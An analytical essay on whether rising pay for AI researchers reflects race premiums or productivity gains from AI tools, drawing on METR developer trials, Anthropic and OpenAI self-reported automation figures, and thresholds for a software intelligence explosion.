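Some forecasts use pay more directly, through the share of research spending that goes to staff. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a lab minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles research effort, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort grows when that input grows by 1 percent. If computing power takes two-thirds of the budget, 1 percent more computing power raises research effort by about 0.67 percent.

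Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use this rule. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts the share of computing power at 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their stock and a broader set of research costs, they get about 75 percent. They settle on 67 percent and estimate the return to research as

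growth of software efficiency ÷ (0.67 × growth of compute + 0.33 × growth of staff)

With their growth rates of 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85 (measured in natural logarithms), this comes to about 0.96. They then multiply this by the share of staff, because automation would expand only the supply of researchers. The result is about 0.32, well below the 1 that a software explosion would need.

Suppose that a third of staff pay is a defence premium, so researchers earn 50 percent more than their contribution is worth. Without the premium, computing power would account for 75 percent of the total and staff for 25 percent, and the result would fall to 0.23. Counting the premium as part of researchers' contribution makes them look more important than they are and makes a software explosion look more likely. The same mistake makes an explosion look less likely in the estimates of σ, so an analyst who combines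 the two methods cannot assume that their errors point the same way.

Few companies publish the figures needed to calculate these shares. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on all staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Computing power therefore made up 75 percent of the combined spending at MiniMax and 72 percent at Z.ai. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 suggest a share of about 55 percent. A larger defence premium in America could explain part of the gap, but ordinary pay is also higher there, and OpenAI's research costs other than computing power include more than staff.

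Accounting rules can also change computing power's share. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Its recorded stock pay was $2.2 billion, so computing power was 73 percent of the two combined. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic would have recorded another $2.9 billion of stock pay if it had gone public by the end of June. That would have cut the share to 54 percent without any change in the company's research, though some of the $2.9 billion relates to earlier periods.

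Any kind of race premium distorts estimates that measure research effort by total spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that analysts must adjust spending for changes in the prices of researchers and chips, and that no ready-made price index exists for AI research. Suppose that research effort and the efficiency of AI software both triple in a year, so the return to research is 1. If staff account for a third of initial spending and their pay doubles, spending quadruples. An analyst who ignored the pay rise would conclude that effort had quadrupled and estimate the return at 0.79.

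### From pay gaps to gaps in ability

Pay also influences views of how much better the best researchers are than others. According to Epoch AI, the superstar effect and race dynamics could explain much of the hundredfold pay gap between star researchers and postdocs, so the gap in ability could be much smaller.

A hundredfold gap in pay could reflect only a 3.3-fold difference in ability. A frontier lab might gain 20 times as much money as a university from the same discovery, and a defence premium might add 50 percent to the star's pay, which together would account for a 30-fold difference. These figures are hypothetical, as is the assumption that pay otherwise rises in proportion to ability.

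Comparing researchers at the same lab removes the difference between employers. A star who earns $30 million makes 30 times as much as a colleague on $1 million. If only the star's pay includes a 50 percent defence premium, the star would make 20 times as much without it. Even the 20-fold gap may overstate the difference in ability, because knowledge of trade secrets, management duties and a slight edge in choosing experiments can all raise a star's pay.

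The gap in ability between top and average researchers could matter a lot in forecasts that involve copying a top researcher. Suppose that research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, and that an AI copy of a top researcher does the work of 100 average researchers. Copying the top researcher instead of an average one would then make research ten times as fast. If the copy does the work of only 3.3 average researchers, research would be 1.8 times as fast.

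Epoch AI doubts that this matters much to people who expect an intelligence explosion. One possible reason is that a company able to copy an average researcher cheaply could run more copies. But this works only if more researchers can replace better ones, and the superstar argument assumes that they can't easily. If judgement about which experiments to run is what matters, thousands of average copies might keep choosing the same ones. A modest advantage in judgement could then be very valuable, and a pay gap would be a poor guide to the size of that advantage.

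Ho and Whitfill note that there is hardly any evidence on whether a researcher who is twice as clever is worth two ordinary ones. They add that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a well-known AI researcher, could not produce unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time.

### Correcting for the premium

One correction is to use pay from employers outside the race. But simply replacing a lab's wages with a trading firm's may change nothing, because a firm that has to match the labs' pay will pay the premium too.

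It would be better to estimate σ from the outside employers' choices. Suppose the race raises pay for a certain kind of researcher from $1 million to $1.5 million. A trading firm that loses nothing when a lab hires one of these researchers will employ fewer of them, until the last one's work is worth $1.5 million to the firm. Its wages therefore still reflect what researchers contribute, however much the labs have raised pay. But a trading firm doesn't train frontier models, so its ability to substitute people for chips may differ from a lab's.

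A study of the labs themselves could at least show how much its results depend on the premium. Whitfill and Wu's equation would only need to divide each year's wage by an assumed 1 + d before comparing it with the price of computing power. If σ stayed on the same side of 1 for every plausible path of d, the premium would matter little to the conclusion. When pay is used to measure gaps in ability, a study could compare stars who would otherwise join a rival lab with stars who would not. The comparison could suggest how large a premium to remove.

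Experiments would make it possible to estimate research production without pay data. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, perhaps using AI workers instead of people to save money.

They also suggest an even easier method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But a doubling may be too small to give a clear answer. If staff and computing power start with equal weight, doubling the staff raises research effort by 33 percent when σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent when σ is 2, a difference that a manager could hardly judge. With ten times the staff, effort would be 1.8 times as high when σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times as high when σ is 2.

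## Direct measurements of how much AI raises research output

Managers may struggle to make such judgements, because even the people who use AI tools can be wrong about how much the tools help. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports a randomised trial run from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers still believed the tools had made them faster.

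### Trials with software developers

METR measures how AI affects developers' speed without using pay data. Developers list tasks they plan to do on their own projects, METR randomly allows or forbids AI for each task, and the developers record how long each one takes. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average time should come from the AI tools.

The 2025 result comes from tools that developers have since replaced. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that AI might have slowed him down a few months earlier, but that he found this much harder to believe with newer models. METR began a second trial in August 2025 to track the change. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

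| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Ten of the original developers, from August 2025 | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

Cutting the time per task by 18 percent would raise output per hour by 22 percent. But both of the later intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the new data unreliable. Bowley warns against posts that present the 18 percent reduction as established.

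The main problem is that developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would forbid it for half their tasks. METR also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. A participant in the first trial had also held back important or daunting tasks, so that trial's result may have been biased in the same way, though less strongly.

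A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers don't submit the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured saving is 10 percent instead of 50 percent.

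METR thinks its estimates of how much AI speeds up developers are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports a speed-up of about 6 percent across the sample, and about 20 percent under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. Both are far from a doubling, but the trial misses many of the heaviest AI users, who may be most like researchers at a frontier lab.

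Surveys can reach those people. In a later survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work around March 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the answers implied gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. They are flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately.

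The time a person would need to do an AI's work can greatly overstate the work's value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic probably would not have paid anyone to spend four years on those fixes. If they were worth three months of an engineer's time, counting them as four years of output would overstate their value 16-fold.

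### What the labs report about themselves

Anthropic's figures are self-reported, but they cover people who build frontier models. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 and faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

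In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also stresses that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

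Tests of specific skills show faster progress. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Its best model made the program about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating this as a gain in real training, because the starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement.

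Claude's judgement about next steps has improved less. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model in 51 percent of cases and those of the best April 2026 model in 64 percent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Researchers with good judgement therefore still had a lot to add in 2026, and tools that carry out their ideas more cheaply could make that judgement more valuable.

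Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 percent for March, so nearly all the increase came within five months. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

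The share of work that Claude leads differs from the resulting gain in output. If the index weights each task by the time people used to spend on it, and they now spend no time on the 26 percent that Claude leads, they could produce about 35 percent more, before counting any help with the rest of their work. The gain would be smaller if supervision took much of the time saved.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar timeline. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents' total running time was less than researchers' total working time until June. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

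Running time measures an input to research, so OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative about output. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI also counts experiments per active experimenter, and that number reached a record in August 2026. This measure is closer to research output, but the company had far more computing power than in 2025, so researchers might have run more experiments even without better tools.

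### From faster coding to faster research

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This seems to conflict with staff who say they produce four times as much. Both could be roughly right, because research also needs computing power, which AI tools do not increase.

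Suppose a lab's staff and computing power stay the same, and staff account for a constant third of research spending. Then

growth in research effort = (growth in output per person)^(1/3)

If each person produces four times as much, research effort rises by 59 percent. Doubling research effort would take an eightfold increase in each person's output. The gain is smaller if AI tools speed up only coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher produces 1.8 times as much, and research effort rises by 21 percent.

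Human review can also slow research. Anthropic found that people could not check code as fast as Claude produced it. With delays like this, code output can rise eightfold while the pace of research rises much less.

The same formula limits how much of a pay rise better tools can explain. If a lab values research as much as before, the value of an additional researcher rises by the same percentage as research effort. A fourfold increase in each person's output would then justify a 59 percent rise in pay, and it would take an eightfold increase to justify doubling pay. These figures use the one-third share, which comes from spending that may itself include a race premium. With a share of one half, a fourfold increase would be enough to double pay.

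### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Even a modest gain today could be the start of a takeoff if each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold for this, a gain of 15 percent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the condition

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

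Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, the number of points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15 percent.

They estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point by comparing two Claude models that are 16 points apart, the older one from February 2025. They assume that AI gave little help at first and that staff later produced four times as much, which works out to 9 percent per point compounded over 16 points. For the gain to be 15 percent per point, research would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

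The 9 percent figure may be too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If AI made research at most twice as fast, as Anthropic's risk report suggests, the gain is at most 4.4 percent per point. But averaging over 16 points could hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. If research speed only doubled over those eight points, each added 9 percent.

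In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say that its most uncertain relationship is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Comparing the dates with the pay record

| Period | Measured automation | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Code per Anthropic engineer is no higher than in 2021 | Top base salaries on American visa applications jump |
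| First half of 2025 | Claude writes little of Anthropic's code at first, and METR's developers are slower with AI | Meta begins its hiring campaign in June |
| Second half of 2025 | Code per Anthropic engineer is rising, and METR's second trial gives unclear results | Meta's largest reported offers appear, and pay surges in China |
| Early 2026 | Claude leads under 1 percent of Anthropic's research, and most OpenAI researchers use agents modestly | No comparable record of new offers |
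| May to August 2026 | Claude writes over 80 percent of merged code and leads 26 percent of research, and OpenAI's agents run for longer than its researchers work | No comparable record of new offers |

The largest reported offers came in the summer of 2025, before most of the measured rise in automation. Eight months after Meta began hiring, Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research. Researchers had hardly begun to rely on AI tools, so those tools are unlikely to have made researchers worth several times as much.

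The size of the offers also suggests that productivity gains from AI were not the main cause of higher pay. Even if METR's 2025 result was badly wrong for frontier labs, and AI already made their researchers 50 percent more productive that summer, this would justify a pay rise of only about 14 percent with computing power held fixed. Some companies tripled salaries in China later that year, which is far more than such a gain could explain.

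None of these measurements comes from Meta, which made the best-known offers. It may have had better internal tools than the figures from other labs suggest. But it was reportedly behind its competitors in AI, so a large advantage in research tools would have been surprising.

If existing automation were the main cause, new offers should also have risen most in 2026, when AI took over far more of the work. The available pay data cannot show whether they did. Anthropic's stock costs rose sharply in the first half of the year, but those costs also reflect hiring and a rising share price.

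### What the dates cannot rule out

A lab may have paid in 2025 for productivity that it expected later. Suppose it offers a researcher a four-year package and expects better tools to double the value of the researcher's work each year. If the first year's work is worth 1, the four years are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, an average of 3.75. The lab could therefore pay almost four times as much as it would without those tools, even though the researcher's productivity has not yet risen at signing and no race is involved. The higher pay is justified only if the researcher stays for the later years, which gives the lab a reason to pay in shares that take four years to earn.

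Forecasters at the time saw some chance of faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 that asked how likely the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, was to triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, said 8 percent. Even a chance that small could support high bids for researchers if the first lab to benefit stood to gain enormously. Expected automation can therefore raise pay with or without a race. Growing sales can too, and the dates don't rule out either explanation.

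The measurements may also miss real gains because they mostly cover coding and the use of AI agents, and researchers can also become more productive by getting more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and lab staff two- to threefold. If the labs' capacity grew at the world rate, computing power per person rose by a factor of 1.1 to 1.65. With computing power accounting for two-thirds of research spending, that would make an additional researcher 7 to 40 percent more valuable in a single year. This could explain part of the rise in pay in 2025 without AI tools or a race.

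### Data for a proper test

A proper test would need quarterly figures from each lab for output per researcher and pay, with staff and computing power held fixed. Labs never hold either fixed, so analysts would have to adjust for changes in both. For example, if output per researcher doubled while computing power per researcher rose 2.5-fold, the extra computing power alone would raise output by 84 percent. Better tools or better people would account for only about a further 9 percent.

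The remaining gain could then be compared with pay:

growth in pay ÷ adjusted growth in output per researcher = growth in pay that better tools do not explain

If pay doubled and adjusted output rose by 30 percent, pay would have grown by a further 54 percent for other reasons. That remainder would include the effects of growing sales and expected productivity as well as any race premium. The calculation also estimates what one more researcher adds from average output, which could mislead if larger teams duplicate one another's work.

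Pay should again mean the value of new offers to people with similar experience. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for staff numbers by seniority, with researchers counted separately from engineers. They also ask how much labs spend on experiments and on running AI for research, and found no public data on the latter.

Total computing power would not be detailed enough to show when researchers switch to different models. After OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced models in August 2026, the computing power it allocated to them in one type of training fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed.

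Output is the hardest part to measure. One possible measure is how quickly labs reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that range from a 1.5-fold reduction a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to a tenfold reduction for the whole process. These estimates are least reliable for models released since 2024, when the largest pay offers appeared.

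Comparing labs would help, because they adopted AI tools at different times. If the tools caused the rise in pay, pay should have risen first where output rose first. However, labs recruit from one another, so higher pay at one lab soon spreads to the rest. A study that only compared labs would therefore miss much of the effect.

Trials could measure what AI tools add. METR is considering trials that are shorter, pay more, or give everyone the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but might make even more of them refuse to join. A lab could avoid some of these refusals by giving randomly chosen teams its newest model and the others the previous one, since nobody would have to work without AI.

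OpenAI has tracked experiments per researcher since January 2025, and Anthropic has figures for code per engineer going back to 2021, so both labs have records that cover the summer of 2025. If each lab published its figures by quarter, along with computing power per researcher and the value of new offers, outsiders could check whether output rose before pay did.
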